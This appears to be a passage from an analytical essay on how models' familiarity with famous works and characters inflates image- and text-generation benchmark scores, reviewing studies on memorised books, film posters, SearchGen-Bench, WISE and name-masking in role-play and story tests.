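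When the researchers replaced one word of a title with a near-synonym, such as "The Shriek" for "The Scream", all five models evoked the original less often, and the pictures that were still recognisable reused less of it. An exact title seems to work partly as a cue for a particular picture, so a benchmark prompt that contains one probably leads to more recall than a prompt that describes the same scene. The cue can fail when many pictures share the same words. "The Kiss" and "Wish You Were Here" are common in captions, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 almost never produced the famous painting or album cover.

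### Film posters drawn and described

In *Modal Aphasia*, Aerni, Swanson and colleagues (2025) tested recall of famous pictures by asking ChatGPT-5 to draw nine detailed, well-known film posters from the films' titles alone. In separate conversations, they asked it to describe the same posters in words. The model could not search the web in either case.

To grade the results, the researchers had another model, Claude Opus 4.1, write a list of requirements for each poster. One requirement for the second Harry Potter film was that Harry hold the Sword of Gryffindor. Claude checked the drawings and descriptions against the same list. The researchers repeated this three times per poster and verified all the results by hand. They allowed slight changes to faces and ignored all lettering except the title.

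The drawings failed about 6% of the requirements on average, and the descriptions failed 45%. ChatGPT-5 drew Harry with the sword but wrote that he was holding a lit wand. About three-quarters of the errors in the descriptions were wrong or invented details rather than omissions, although the prompt asked for accuracy over completeness.

The grading method probably exaggerates the gap somewhat. Whenever a drawing or description contained a major invention, such as a character who is not on the poster, the researchers added a requirement that it be absent. All the major inventions came from descriptions, so the added requirements were ones that descriptions were likely to fail. But smaller mistakes were also about five times as common in the descriptions, so the gap does not depend on these added requirements.

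ChatGPT-5 would score about 94% on a benchmark that used these nine prompts and counted the share of requirements met. That score would reflect an excellent memory for nine pictures and indicate very little about how well the model draws in general. Aerni and colleagues also tried Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, Grok 3 and Grok 4, and none accurately reproduced any of the posters. Yet Gemini 2.5 Flash Image did very well on GenEval's everyday objects when Kamath and colleagues had people judge its pictures. Evidently a model can be good at drawing what a prompt describes without being able to recall famous posters. A benchmark full of iconic images could therefore change the ranking of models as well as raise their scores.

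### Why asking in words can mislead

The poster experiment suggests that a subject can be familiar to a model even if the model describes it badly. ChatGPT-5 could draw the posters almost perfectly, although its written answers made it seem to know them poorly. A test author who looks for unfamiliar subjects by keeping the ones a model describes badly may therefore still choose familiar ones.

Aerni and colleagues then looked for the same gap under controlled conditions, using Janus-Pro and Harmon, two smaller open models that can draw and write. They created 600 portraits of fictional people, one for every combination of a set of eye colours, hair colours, hairstyles and accessories. They gave each person a made-up name, such as Halsey Welson, and trained the models to draw each portrait from the name. The training changed only the language part of each model, which also writes its text,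 so anything the models learned about the faces was stored there.

The models drew the right features for most names. When the researchers asked multiple-choice questions about the same people, such as what colour someone's eyes were, accuracy was about a third of what it had been for the drawings, and barely better than the roughly 20% expected from guessing. Multiple choice should have made the written task easier, because the correct answer was always listed.

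A second experiment tested composition. The researchers generated 840 simple images that varied in shape, position, background colour and background pattern. They invented a word for each option, such as "leamasifer" for a triangle, and used four of these words as the prompt for each image. The models trained on 80% of the possible combinations and then drew the remaining 20% with high accuracy. Those combinations were absent from the training images, so the models must have learned what each word meant and combined the meanings.

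The models still could not explain the words. Janus-Pro put the shape in the right place in about 97% of its images, but when asked what the position words meant, it scored below the 25% expected from guessing. It did slightly better on the words for shapes, getting about 23% right, compared with 14% expected from guessing.

These experiments trained the models only to turn names into pictures, so the models had no text from which to learn what the names meant. Famous subjects usually appear in both pictures and text. Many documents describe Gandalf's hat and beard, but few list everything on a film poster, so the gap is probably smaller for him than for the posters. The opposite gap is also possible, because a language model could describe a character accurately from a novel even if its training data included no picture of that character.

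A better way to check whether an image generator is familiar with a subject is therefore to ask for a picture using only the name and compare the result with pictures of the real subject. A wrong written answer is weak evidence that the part of the system that draws is unfamiliar with the subject.

### How much of a book a model can reproduce

Recall of text is easier to measure, because a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. When researchers have access to these probabilities, they can calculate how likely the model is to reproduce a passage without generating it thousands of times. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, did this for 200 books and 14 models that anyone can download. They gave a model 50 tokens from a book as a prompt and calculated the probability that it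 would continue with exactly the next 50:

p = p₁ × p₂ × … × p₅₀

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token after the prompt, p₂ is the probability of the second token given the prompt and the correct first token, and so on. The Understanding AI article *Meta's Llama 3.1 can recall 42 percent of the first Harry Potter* illustrates the calculation with the prompt "My favorite sandwich is". If the next four words have probabilities of 0.2, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the model will answer "peanut butter and jelly" about 10% of the time.

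The probability of reproducing a 50-token passage is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so it shrinks quickly. If every token has a probability of 90%, the whole passage has a probability of about 0.5%. To reach 50%, the tokens need an average probability of about 98.6%. A single wrong token counts as a failure, so the method misses passages that a model would reproduce almost perfectly.

The researchers repeated the calculation through the whole book, moving forward ten characters at a time. *The Great Gatsby* alone gave about 27,000 overlapping passages. They calculated the share of the book's characters that fell within at least one passage whose probability exceeded a chosen threshold.

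In the current version of the study, with a threshold of 50%, this share is 43.26% for the first Harry Potter book in Llama 3.1 70B, which Meta released in July 2024. It is 0.12% for *Sandman Slim*, a much less famous 2009 novel by Richard Kadrey. With a threshold of 1%, the shares are 90.89% and 0.38%. Meta had included both books in the training data. The first version of the study reported 42% and 0.13% at the 50% threshold. The Harry Potter figure changed because the researchers changed the number format they used to run the model.

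The results for nine fantasy and young-adult novels, with a threshold of 0.1%, show how much recall depends on both the book and the model:

| Book | Llama 3.1 70B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | 96.27% | 2.62% |
| *The Fellowship of the Ring* | 79.75% | 2.29% |
| *The Hobbit* | 68.69% | 2.00% |
| *A Game of Thrones* | 39.39% | 0.78% |
| *The Hunger Games* | 14.21% | 0.24% |
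| *Twilight* | 5.67% | 0.00% |
| *The Subtle Knife* | 1.75% | 0.10% |
| *Sandman Slim* | 0.43% | 0.29% |
| *Wizard's First Rule* | 0.30% | 0.09% |

The most heavily memorised books are very famous, but fame does not guarantee recall. *Twilight* was a worldwide bestseller and became a film series, yet its share is far below that of *The Hobbit*. *Wizard's First Rule* became a television series but is at the bottom of the table. For books with very low shares, much of what the model can reproduce is the copyright notice. The researchers picked half of the 200 books by hand, including many bestsellers, so the collection is not a fair sample of books. Even so, most of the books had shares below 2%.

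Two checks suggest that the method detects memorisation rather than lucky guesses. In books published after the Llama models' training cutoff, the only passages above the threshold were copyright notices and popular quotations. Microsoft did not train its Phi 4 model on whole copyrighted books, and the Phi 4 passages that the researchers examined closely were famous quotations that the model had probably learned from other sources.

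A model may assign high probabilities to separate passages of a book and still be unable to reproduce a long text in one run, because each calculation starts from a fresh piece of the real book. Cooper and colleagues did get a nearly exact copy of all 304 pages of the first Harry Potter book from Llama 3.1 70B, by starting it with "Mr. and Mrs. D" and supplying chapter headings where it stopped. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) tested commercial models and recovered 95.8% of the same book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1, but most of its experiments yielded 10% or less.

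A benchmark that asks a model to continue the opening of *Harry Potter* could therefore measure mostly recall in some models and hardly any in others. Whether memorising books also raises scores on other tasks, such as writing new dialogue, is a separate question.

### Knowing a story without its words

A model can describe a novel's plot and characters without being able to reproduce its text, because it learns the two from different training examples. The exact wording of a page appears only in copies of the book and in quotations. The fact that Harry Potter goes to a school for wizards appears in reviews, summaries, forum posts and fan fiction, phrased in thousands of ways. Learning that fact helps a model predict all of those documents, whereas memorizing a sentence helps only where that sentence occurs again.

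The calculation for 50-token passages is also very strict. Suppose a model gives every correct token in a book a probability of 50%. Its probability of reproducing a 50-token passage would be 0.5⁵⁰, or about one in a quadrillion. It would count as having no recall of the book, even though it could guess half the tokens.

Researchers who try to make models forget particular books treat reproducing a book's text and answering questions about its content as separate abilities. The tests described in *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) give each its own score. Alkhatib and colleagues mention a version of Llama 2 that still produced terms from the Harry Potter books after its makers had tried to make it forget them.

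A model can also memorise text that it would almost never reproduce. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues compared books in Llama 3.1 70B's training data with books the same authors published after the model's training cutoff. They removed older quotations from each newer book and used the highest probability of any remaining passage as a baseline. A passage in the older book counted as memorised only if its probability exceeded that baseline. By this measure the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% was likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. For another novel, *Killer Instinct*, they found effectively no memorisation.

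A test author cannot assume that a model is unfamiliar with a book just because the model fails to recite it. Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce almost none of the text of *Wizard's First Rule*, but it may have learned the book's hero, villain and ending from fan sites and episode summaries. That knowledge could still raise its score on a prompt about those characters.

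## Image generators on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

The third step of the argument is that gains on a famous subject do not carry over to other subjects. Knowing what Gandalf looks like does not help a model draw another character, because his hat gives no clue to what that character wears. Skill in drawing might carry over, though. A prompt that only names its subject tests both knowledge and drawing skill, while a full description, like the one of Oda Merrin, tests mainly drawing skill.

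### How SearchGen-Bench works

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Search Beyond What Can Be Taught*, tested nine current generators on subjects that were probably familiar to them and others that probably were not. They began with 20,840 prompts that people had sent to a commercial image platform (10,840 according to an appendix). They sorted the failures into twelve categories, including recent events, game characters, historical armour, app screenshots and labelled diagrams. They also extracted 31,537 people, characters, objects and other entities from the requests. A language model then wrote new prompts about these entities, each requiring facts that a generator was likely to lack. These new prompts therefore reflect real demand but are not the users' own words.

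The resulting test, SearchGen-Bench, has 751 prompts in two groups. Generators handle the 100 "NoSearch" prompts well from their training alone. The 651 "Search-Intensive" prompts require outside knowledge, such as what the official mascot of the 2025 Osaka Expo looks like.

A judge model, Gemini 3 Flash, marks each picture on up to nine components, and the benchmark averages the marks on a scale from 0 to 100. Four components assess knowledge: a checklist, a rubric written for the prompt, faithfulness to the prompt, and resemblance to reference pictures. The other five assess rendering: image quality, lettering, natural appearance, composition and physical plausibility. For example, one prompt puts the Chinese celebrity Yang Chaoyue in a field in the 1970s, and its checklist includes whether the face is recognisably hers and whether the hoe has the right shape. The judge's marks had a rank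 correlation of 0.87 with people's ratings of 500 pictures, though agreement was weaker on prompts with a lot of text.

| Generator | NoSearch | Search-Intensive | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bagel (open) | 49.3 | 21.5 | −27.8 |
| Flux.2-Klein-4B (open) | 51.0 | 24.1 | −26.9 |
| Flux.2-Klein-9B (open) | 57.8 | 26.7 | −31.1 |
| Qwen-Image (open) | 67.4 | 27.9 | −39.5 |
| Qwen-Image-2 | 70.7 | 31.6 | −39.1 |
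| SeedDream-4.0 | 67.9 | 45.9 | −22.0 |
| Nano Banana | 63.1 | 44.1 | −19.0 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 75.0 | 65.3 | −9.7 |
| GPT-Image-2 | 71.1 | 71.0 | −0.1 |

Three of the four open models tested by Wang and colleagues were well behind the other generators even on the NoSearch prompts, which cover subjects the generators supposedly knew. Wang and colleagues report that every generator scored between 63 and 75 on these prompts, but their appendix shows those three between 49 and 58. The appendix scores conflict with their conclusion that open and commercial generators perform about equally well until a prompt requires knowledge the generators lack.

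### How the choice of prompts widened the gap

The researchers chose the NoSearch prompts because generators do well on them, so a high average on that group was guaranteed. Suppose a generator's scores on 751 prompts are spread evenly between 20 and 80, for reasons unrelated to familiarity. If the best 100 go in one group and the other 651 in another, the groups will average 76 and 46. This 30-point gap is about as large as the one for Flux.2-Klein-9B.

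Selection probably explains some of the real gap, but is unlikely to explain all of it. An appendix indicates that the grouping relied on the performance of Qwen-Image, which has the largest fall of all nine generators, followed by its successor, Qwen-Image-2. Selection would produce this pattern, but the Qwen models may also combine good drawing ability with unusually limited knowledge.

A fairer method would sort the prompts by familiarity before generating any pictures. Wang and colleagues had some of the data needed for this, including an estimated training frequency for each entity, but they do not report scores by that estimate. They stress that 93.1% of the entities appear in only one prompt, but rarity in requests is a poor measure of rarity in training data. Gandalf might appear in only one of 20,000 requests and still have tens of thousands of training pictures.

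### Does the drawing itself get worse?

If drawing skill transfers, a generator that has never learned a character should draw the wrong character well, so its knowledge scores would fall but its rendering scores would not. Wang and colleagues report this pattern, writing that rendering components "hold steady" on the Search-Intensive prompts. As evidence they cite Flux.2-Klein-9B, whose image quality of 36.8 on those prompts is higher than its checklist score of 24.2. But the same generator's image quality was 63.8 on the NoSearch prompts, so it fell by 27 points.

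| Component | Flux.2-Klein-9B, NoSearch | Flux.2-Klein-9B, Search-Intensive | GPT-Image-2, NoSearch | GPT-Image-2, Search-Intensive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | 63.8 | 24.2 | 78.6 | 71.2 |
| Rubric | 59.8 | 23.1 | 75.6 | 70.1 |
| Faithfulness to prompt | 51.3 | 17.2 | 70.8 | 69.2 |
| Resemblance to references | 43.7 | 16.9 | 64.3 | 66.0 |
| Image quality | 63.8 | 36.8 | 69.0 | 75.1 |
| Lettering | 31.3 | 7.2 | 67.7 | 75.9 |
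| Natural appearance | 52.5 | 32.9 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| Composition | 72.3 | 40.4 | 77.7 | 80.4 |
| Physical plausibility | 66.7 | 48.6 | 73.9 | 77.3 |

Flux.2-Klein-9B's scores fall by an average of 34 points on the four knowledge components and 24 points on the five rendering components. In the other three open generators, rendering scores fall by an average of 19 to 35 points.

This could mean that drawing skill transfers only partly, as stated in the third step, but there are at least two other explanations. The hard prompts may ask for pictures that are more difficult to draw. They include requests for a timeline of Chinese dynasties with accurate dates and an Aztec-style infographic of DNA replication, which need many small, correct words in the right places. Flux.2-Klein-9B was already poor at lettering on the NoSearch prompts. The judge may also let one fault lower its other marks, because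 it is given the checklist and reference pictures when it grades composition. That might help explain why composition fell by 32 points, even though a picture with a wrong character can still be well composed.

GPT-Image-2's total score barely changed because its knowledge scores fell by about 3 points on average while its rendering scores rose by about 5. On the checklist alone it lost 7.4 points, so even the most stable system did somewhat worse on what the prompts were designed to test. Its rendering scores might have risen because it is good at text-heavy pictures, or because the judge gives a picture higher marks when the subject is right. Whatever the reason, the two groups of prompts evidently differ in more than familiarity.

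Some of the difference comes from the text-heavy prompts. Wang and colleagues split the hard group into prompts that benefit from reference pictures, such as those about celebrities, and prompts that benefit from written facts, such as scientific infographics. Flux.2-Klein-9B scored 29.6 on the picture prompts and 18.9 on the text prompts, and Qwen-Image-2 scored 37.2 and 22.9. On the picture prompts, which are more relevant to famous characters, the drop from the NoSearch group is about 28 points for Flux.2-Klein-9B and 34 for Qwen-Image-2, compared with 31 and 39 for the whole hard group. These drops are still large, though selection affects them too.

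### Supplying the missing knowledge

A cleaner experiment keeps the prompt and generator the same and changes only the information available. Wang and colleagues had another model search for information to fill every apparent gap in a prompt and pass the results to the generator. On the picture prompts, this "blind" search raised scores from 29.6 to 36.0 for Flux.2-Klein-9B, from 32.8 to 39.7 for Qwen-Image and from 37.2 to 45.3 for Qwen-Image-2.

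The gains of 6 to 8 points are much smaller than the gap between the two groups. They probably understate the effect of missing knowledge, because searching also makes some pictures worse. On the NoSearch prompts, it lowered the same generators' scores by 5 to 11 points, often by replacing something the generator would have drawn correctly with an unsuitable reference. A more selective search raised scores on the picture prompts by 10 to 12 points, but that method also kept the better of two pictures for every prompt, which raised scores by 6 to 9 points even where no search was necessary.

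*Unify-Agent* describes a similar experiment with 200 prompts about rare characters, scenes and objects from its FactIP benchmark. The researchers gave Bagel the prompt alone, with background text, with two correct reference pictures, or with both the text and the pictures. The pictures helped much more than the text, and using both gave slightly worse results than the pictures alone. This is good evidence that generators fail on rare subjects partly because they have not learned what those subjects look like. It is weaker evidence about how skilled the generators are, because a reference picture also gives them something to copy.

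Wang and colleagues' training experiment is a closer test of transfer. They trained Flux.2-Klein-4B and Bagel further on other prompts from their dataset, with search results supplied, and then tested them on the hard prompts without search. Flux.2-Klein-4B rose from 24.1 to 25.0 and Bagel from 21.5 to 22.4. Most entities occur in only one prompt, so few of the test subjects can have appeared in this training, and the gain of about one point should mostly reflect transfer. Flux.2-Klein-4B gained 2.8 points when it could use search results in the test, which suggests that it had mainly learned to use references better.

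These results fit the claim that training on one subject improves performance only on that subject, but the training used only about 7,000 pairs of pictures and took a day. A generator's original training is far larger and might teach more general skills.

### Popular with players, unfamiliar to a generator

Wang and colleagues use Jingliu, a swordswoman from the Chinese role-playing game *Honkai: Star Rail*, to show that a picture can depend on details of costume, weapon and colour that are hard to convey in words. The game has players around the world, so she also illustrates how a subject can be popular with the public but unfamiliar to a model, though they give no score for her.

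Jingliu's fans may have posted many pictures of her, but a generator learns her name only from captions that include it. A captioning model that does not recognise her may write "a woman with long pale hair and a sword", which does not link the picture to her name. Captions that give her name only in Chinese may help little with an English prompt.

A subject can also become popular after a model's training data was collected. *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models* (2026), which uses Wikipedia page views as one measure of fame, restricts the dates it covers for this reason and gives Greenland as an example. A benchmark author who judged Jingliu's familiarity by her current following could therefore put her in the wrong group, especially for an older generator.

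### What built-in search changes

Wang and colleagues attribute the small drops in Nano Banana Pro's and GPT-Image-2's scores to search tools inside those systems. They state in the main text that live search runs behind GPT-Image-2's API, the interface developers use to send it requests, but acknowledge in an appendix that public documentation does not specify whether the commercial systems look anything up. They also rank the hard prompts by difficulty using Nano Banana Pro's scores "without any retrieval augmentation", which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it was already searching.

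The companies' documents describe search as an option. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) lists live web search as part of a "thinking mode", which the company tested separately from the standard mode. eWeek's *OpenAI Debuts ChatGPT Images 2.0, Bringing Reasoning to AI Image Creation* reports that this mode was reserved for paying ChatGPT subscribers, while developers received the model through the API. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-Image-2* lists function calling, which lets a model use outside tools, as unsupported and mentions no search tool. The code examples in Google's *Nano Banana image generation* require the developer to add Google Search to a request.

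If Wang and colleagues sent plain prompts through these interfaces, both systems may have worked from their training alone, though undocumented search is possible. Even a search might not have supplied the most useful information, because Nano Banana Pro could retrieve only text from the web, according to The Decoder's *Google explains the differences between its three Nano Banana image generation models*. The later Nano Banana 2 can also look up reference pictures, though not of people.

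More or newer training data could explain the results just as well. heise online's *ChatGPT gets new image AI that thinks along and researches the web* reported that the new model's knowledge extends to December 2025, about four months before its release in April 2026. The mascot of a 2025 exposition could easily have been in its training data, and many of the other "Search-Intensive" subjects may also have been familiar to GPT-Image-2. Search, familiarity or transferable skill could each explain its nearly unchanged score, so the score neither supports nor refutes the third step.

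A subject's absence from the training data matters much less for a system that searches the web, because the system can find a picture of Jingliu and use it. Famous subjects may still have an advantage, because the web has more and clearer pictures of them. Oda Merrin would remain as unfamiliar as before, because there are no pictures of her. A benchmark author who wants an unseen subject for such a system has to check the web as well as the training cutoff.

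Search also creates a new way to score well without composing anything. Wang and colleagues describe a "copy effect", in which a generator needs only one detail from a reference picture but also reproduces its background or layout. The output might then closely match a picture that the system had just found and that was never in its training data, and it would still get full marks on a checklist.

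*Agentic Image Generation in the Wild* (2026) draws its subjects from recent news, but a new subject can still be too easy for the benchmark. Its selection procedure rejected a T-shirt that the fashion model Winnie Harlow wore to the 2026 World Cup as too easy, even though the shirt was too new for most generators to have learned. News photographs tend to show such an item as their main subject, so a search provides a clean reference. The procedure then looked through the photographs for something the articles had not mentioned and picked a bag shaped like a face, which is difficult because it is hard to find and to isolate in a picture, rather than because it is new.

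### Tests of knowledge on purpose

Some benchmarks test world knowledge deliberately. *WISE* (Niu, Ning and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 prompts that require a generator to infer what to draw. They cover culture, time and space, and natural science. "Einstein's favorite musical instrument" should produce a violin. A candle in space should not burn as it does on Earth, because there is no oxygen. Each prompt comes with an explanation of the knowledge required.

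GPT-4o judges each picture's consistency with the intended meaning (C), its realism (R) and its aesthetic quality (A). The final score, on a scale from 0 to 1, is

WiScore = (0.7·C + 0.2·R + 0.1·A) / 2

The division by 2 implies that each part has a maximum of 2. A beautiful, realistic picture of Einstein's piano would then get C = 0, R = 2 and A = 2, for a score of 0.30. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 0.32 over the whole test, slightly more than a generator would get for beautiful, realistic pictures that always showed the wrong thing. FLUX.1-dev scored 0.50, the best of ten specialised image generators, and GPT-4o's image generator scored 0.80.

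*Align Beyond Prompts* (Zhang, Tian and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similar benchmark, ABP, with 2,060 prompts. For example, "A chameleon camouflaged on a red leaf" implies that the chameleon is red. The scoring method turns each prompt into an average of about nine checks, including some for things the prompt states outright. A picture's score is the share of checks it passes. If there were three checks, for the chameleon, the red leaf and the red skin, a green chameleon on a red leaf would score two-thirds. In separate ratings by people, all eight models did well on factual scenes and worse on chemical ones.

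As with FactIP, it is fair for these scores to depend partly on how familiar the subject is. If a generator can depict Einstein's instrument but not an obscure physicist's, it should score lower on the obscure physicist.

WISE and ABP also test a different kind of knowledge from SearchGen-Bench's character prompts. Violins and chameleons are common subjects, but a generator may not connect the prompt to the right picture. By contrast, it could not work out what Jingliu wears by reasoning alone. Zhang and colleagues tested a method that supplies the missing knowledge when the generator runs, without retraining it. Scores on 200 of the hardest prompts rose by about 43%. Some of that rise may be chance, since prompts chosen for their low scores tend to do better on a second attempt, but it suggests that the generators could often draw the right thing once they were told what it was.

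A model that can state a fact in text won't necessarily use it in a picture. Niu and colleagues found that models which combine a language model with an image generator mostly did worse on WISE than specialised generators, despite understanding text better. GPT-4o was the main exception. This is roughly the reverse of the film poster experiment, where ChatGPT-5 drew details it could not describe.

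### Comparisons of famous and obscure works

No published study appears to have tested image or video generators with matched prompts about a famous franchise and an obscure work. The third step therefore has no direct test for the comparison that matters most here, a character like Gandalf compared with one like Oda Merrin.

Existing collections of characters are mostly used for copyright research. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* lists four earlier ones, with between 5 and 203 characters. Its own collection includes both very famous game characters, such as Donkey Kong, and less mainstream ones, such as Akira Yuki from the fighting game *Virtua Fighter*. That range would suit a test of familiarity, but the study measures whether services refuse to draw the characters, not how well they draw them.

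The closest thing to a direct test is evidence against the argument that famous subjects inflate scores. *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?* (2026) had OpenAI's video generator Sora 2 depict tourist attractions and compared the accuracy of the results with each attraction's Wikipedia page views. The correlations were weak and the slopes close to zero. Sora 2 depicted attractions that differed enormously in popularity with about the same accuracy, and its errors were mostly in local details.

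Skill at drawing churches and towers may well transfer from one building to another. But page views measure public interest, and tourists can photograph a building thousands of times even if few people visit its Wikipedia page. If even the less popular attractions had plenty of training examples, the log-linear trend would predict only small differences between them. The result also comes from a single generator, and it may not apply to invented characters, which have no photographs.

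Some evidence also suggests that familiarity can make a picture harder to get right. *Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) used Gemini 3 Pro Image, the model behind Nano Banana Pro, to create and then alter pictures of known and invented objects. Invented objects were by far the easiest to create and modify, and known objects were the hardest. The paper suggests that the model tends to preserve the usual form of an object it learned in training. The researchers noticed the difference in difficulty while preparing a dataset and did not measure it in a controlled experiment.

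## Famous characters and novels in tests of text generation

Text allows a more direct test of familiarity than pictures do, because researchers can hide a famous character's name and leave the rest of the prompt unchanged. In name replacement, researchers swap the names in a famous work for other names or placeholders to prevent recognition. If a model's score then falls, the model was probably using something it had learned about the character or work.

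In most of these experiments, however, a model speaks as a character or answers questions about a script or novel. Few involve writing stories, and the effect of familiarity differs greatly between tasks.

### Role-play with the name hidden

In a role-play test, the prompt contains a character profile and some earlier dialogue, and the model writes the character's next reply. Most of the characters come from well-known books, films and series. In *Rethinking Role-Playing Evaluation*, Peng and Chen (2026) tested whether models do well partly because they already know these characters.

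They used two existing benchmarks: CharacterEval, which is in Chinese and has 77 characters, and RoleAgentBench, which has 54 characters from Chinese and English scripts, including the Harry Potter films. They replaced the character's name throughout each prompt with "anonymous character". After the model replied, they put the real name back so that the judge would not mark the reply down for containing a placeholder.

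On CharacterEval, a scoring model rates each reply from 1 to 5 on twelve measures. Five of them concern how well the reply fits the character, and their averages were as follows:

| Model | Name shown | Name masked | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.884 | 2.792 | −0.092 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.251 | 3.229 | −0.022 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 2.907 | 2.913 | +0.006 |

Only GPT-4o's drop was statistically significant, and it amounted to about 2% of the four-point scale. Across all twelve measures and three models, masking lowered 31 of 36 scores, but only five drops were significant, all of them GPT-4o's. Masking left the order of the models unchanged but widened the gap between Llama and GPT-4o from 0.023 to 0.121.

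On RoleAgentBench, GPT-4o-mini judged pairs of replies, and a reply won only if the judge preferred it in both orders of presentation. Replies written with the character's name shown won more often than those written with it masked. The judge was told to favour a more distinctive speaking style and more knowledge of the role, and a model familiar with the character can supply both.

Peng and Chen conclude that earlier results may have benefited from memorised characters, and they recommend masking as the fairer test. They want role-play scores to predict how well a model could imitate someone absent from its training data, such as a little-known real person. If a chatbot will only ever play Harry Potter, however, knowledge of the character is part of the ability a test should measure.

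### Why masking may miss some familiarity

A model can often identify the masked character, so the small drops do not show that familiarity contributes little. Peng and Chen replaced only the name of the character the model was playing, so a profile of Harry Potter could still list Ron and Hermione as his friends. They acknowledge that such names, along with nicknames and well-known traits, can reveal who the character is.

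In one of their examples, Professor McGonagall asks Draco Malfoy about his behaviour at a flying lesson, and her question mentions Potter, Quidditch and Gryffindor. With Malfoy's name masked, the model still mentioned Longbottom's Remembrall, a magical object from that scene, and used an insult from the books. It may have taken some of this from the profile or the earlier dialogue, but any model that had learned the Harry Potter stories would easily have recognised the scene.

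The knowledge scores fit this explanation. If masking had cut GPT-4o off from what it had learned about the characters, these scores should have fallen most. But all three fell by only 0.04 to 0.05, and none of the drops was significant. About half of GPT-4o's total loss on the five character measures came from the rating of the character's behaviour, which fell from 2.839 to 2.607.

That measure is also very sensitive to the prompt. In a second experiment, Peng and Chen kept the names masked and added a four-letter personality type, such as INTJ, with an explanation of the categories. The model had produced the type by answering a personality questionnaire in character, so it added no outside facts about the character. GPT-4o's behaviour score still rose from 2.541 to 3.337 across 43 characters, more than three times the loss from masking. If a personality label can change the score that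 much, a strange placeholder might too. A profile that repeatedly refers to "anonymous character" could lead a model to write a blander reply even if the model had never heard of the character.

Masking the names of obscure characters would help separate these effects. A model knows little about such characters, so any drop in their scores would come mostly from the placeholder. Human judges would also help. Peng and Chen had two people compare replies for five Harry Potter characters, but those comparisons tested the personality labels, with the names masked throughout.

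The role-play prompts also describe each character in some detail, as the Gandalf prompt does, so the name has less to add.

### Renaming the cast of a television series

Jiang and Ferraro (2024), in *Beyond Math*, found much larger drops in tests of story understanding. They took six existing benchmarks based on television series, films and novels, and compared three ways of replacing the names. In a line from *Friends*, for example, Phoebe could become:

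- a placeholder, "Speaker A"
- another English name, Susan
- a Chinese name, Xiaomei

To find out which kind of replacement name best prevents recognition, researchers collected 200 passages of about 312 words from 40 works and asked GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek V3 to name the source of each. All three models were good at this when the passages kept the original names. Replacing those with Chinese names reduced the models' accuracy the most.

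They then ran the six benchmarks with the original and the replaced names. The lists of replacements in an appendix give Chinese names for these tests. The scores are on a scale from 0 to 100, though the benchmarks calculate them in different ways:

| Task | What the model does | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speaker guessing | Chooses who said each line | 78.2 → 32.0 | 61.4 → 31.9 | 60.8 → 29.7 |
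| Coreference | Links mentions of the same character | 58.3 → 49.6 | 56.7 → 48.3 | 47.4 → 34.6 |
| *Friends* questions | Finds the answer in a dialogue | 44.3 → 38.6 | 45.7 → 42.9 | 42.8 → 39.4 |
| Episode summaries | Writes a summary | 37.5 → 28.7 | 40.1 → 25.9 | 35.6 → 19.3 |
| *CSI* roles | Marks mentions of the culprit | 50.1 → 32.9 | 48.3 → 34.7 | 45.1 → 29.8 |
| Personality | Chooses a trait for a character | 56.0 → 52.0 | 62.0 → 46.0 | 44.0 → 40.0 |

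All 18 scores fell. Jiang and Ferraro give the largest drop as 45.2% in their abstract and 45.8% in their introduction, but in their results GPT-4o lost 46.2 points on speaker guessing, or 59% of its original score. Drops on the other five tasks ranged from only 2.8 to 17.2 points.

Only the summaries require a model to write its own text. The other five tasks test reading, and their answers are a choice, a label or a phrase from the passage. Most of this study is therefore indirect evidence about generative benchmarks.

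### Why speaker guessing falls so far

In the speaker-guessing task, the model reads a scene without speaker labels and matches each line to a character. In one scene from *The Big Bang Theory*, someone who has just won a relationship quiz proposes taking on "Koothrappali and his dog" next. A regular viewer would guess Sheldon because the boast is typical of him, but a reader who had never seen the series would have few clues to who was speaking.

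Once Sheldon has a new name, knowing the series no longer helps a model choose that name from the list. Jiang and Ferraro tried to make up for this with short character descriptions written by GPT-4, but these made little difference. The models ended up scoring about 30 to 32. Guessing among four characters would give 25, so they may have done only slightly better than chance.

Jiang and Ferraro attribute the original scores mainly to verbatim memory of the scripts, but their results do not separate this from general knowledge of the characters. Renaming the characters would also remove the advantage of knowing that Sheldon is competitive and Penny is not. Both kinds of knowledge are forms of subject familiarity, so the drop in scores after renaming is good evidence that familiarity matters in this task.

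The difference in scores between the original and renamed versions is a poor estimate of inflation because the versions are not equally difficult. The original names characters whose personalities the model has already learned, while the renamed version relies on short descriptions that hardly help. It lacks information, like a picture prompt that names Oda Merrin without describing her.

Jiang and Ferraro also tried to discourage recall through instructions. One prompt told the model to answer from memory without reasoning, and another told it to reason from relationships, events and personalities without retrieving the lines. With the original names, GPT-4o scored about 78 on speaker guessing with no special instruction, 77 to 78 when told to use memory, and 70 when told to reason. The first two scores are similar, which suggests that GPT-4o was already relying on memory, but this is weak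 evidence because a model may not follow instructions about how to reach an answer.

The reasoning prompt lowered every model's speaker-guessing score by several points with the original names, although according to the abstract it "maintains performance". Combined with replaced names, it lowered 15 of the 18 scores further and raised only two. Telling a model to ignore what it knows does not look like a dependable way to remove the effect of familiarity. The smallest of these changes may be noise, since DeepSeek V3's ordinary speaker-guessing score is 60.8 in the main results and 56.4 in an appendix.

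### What else changes with the names

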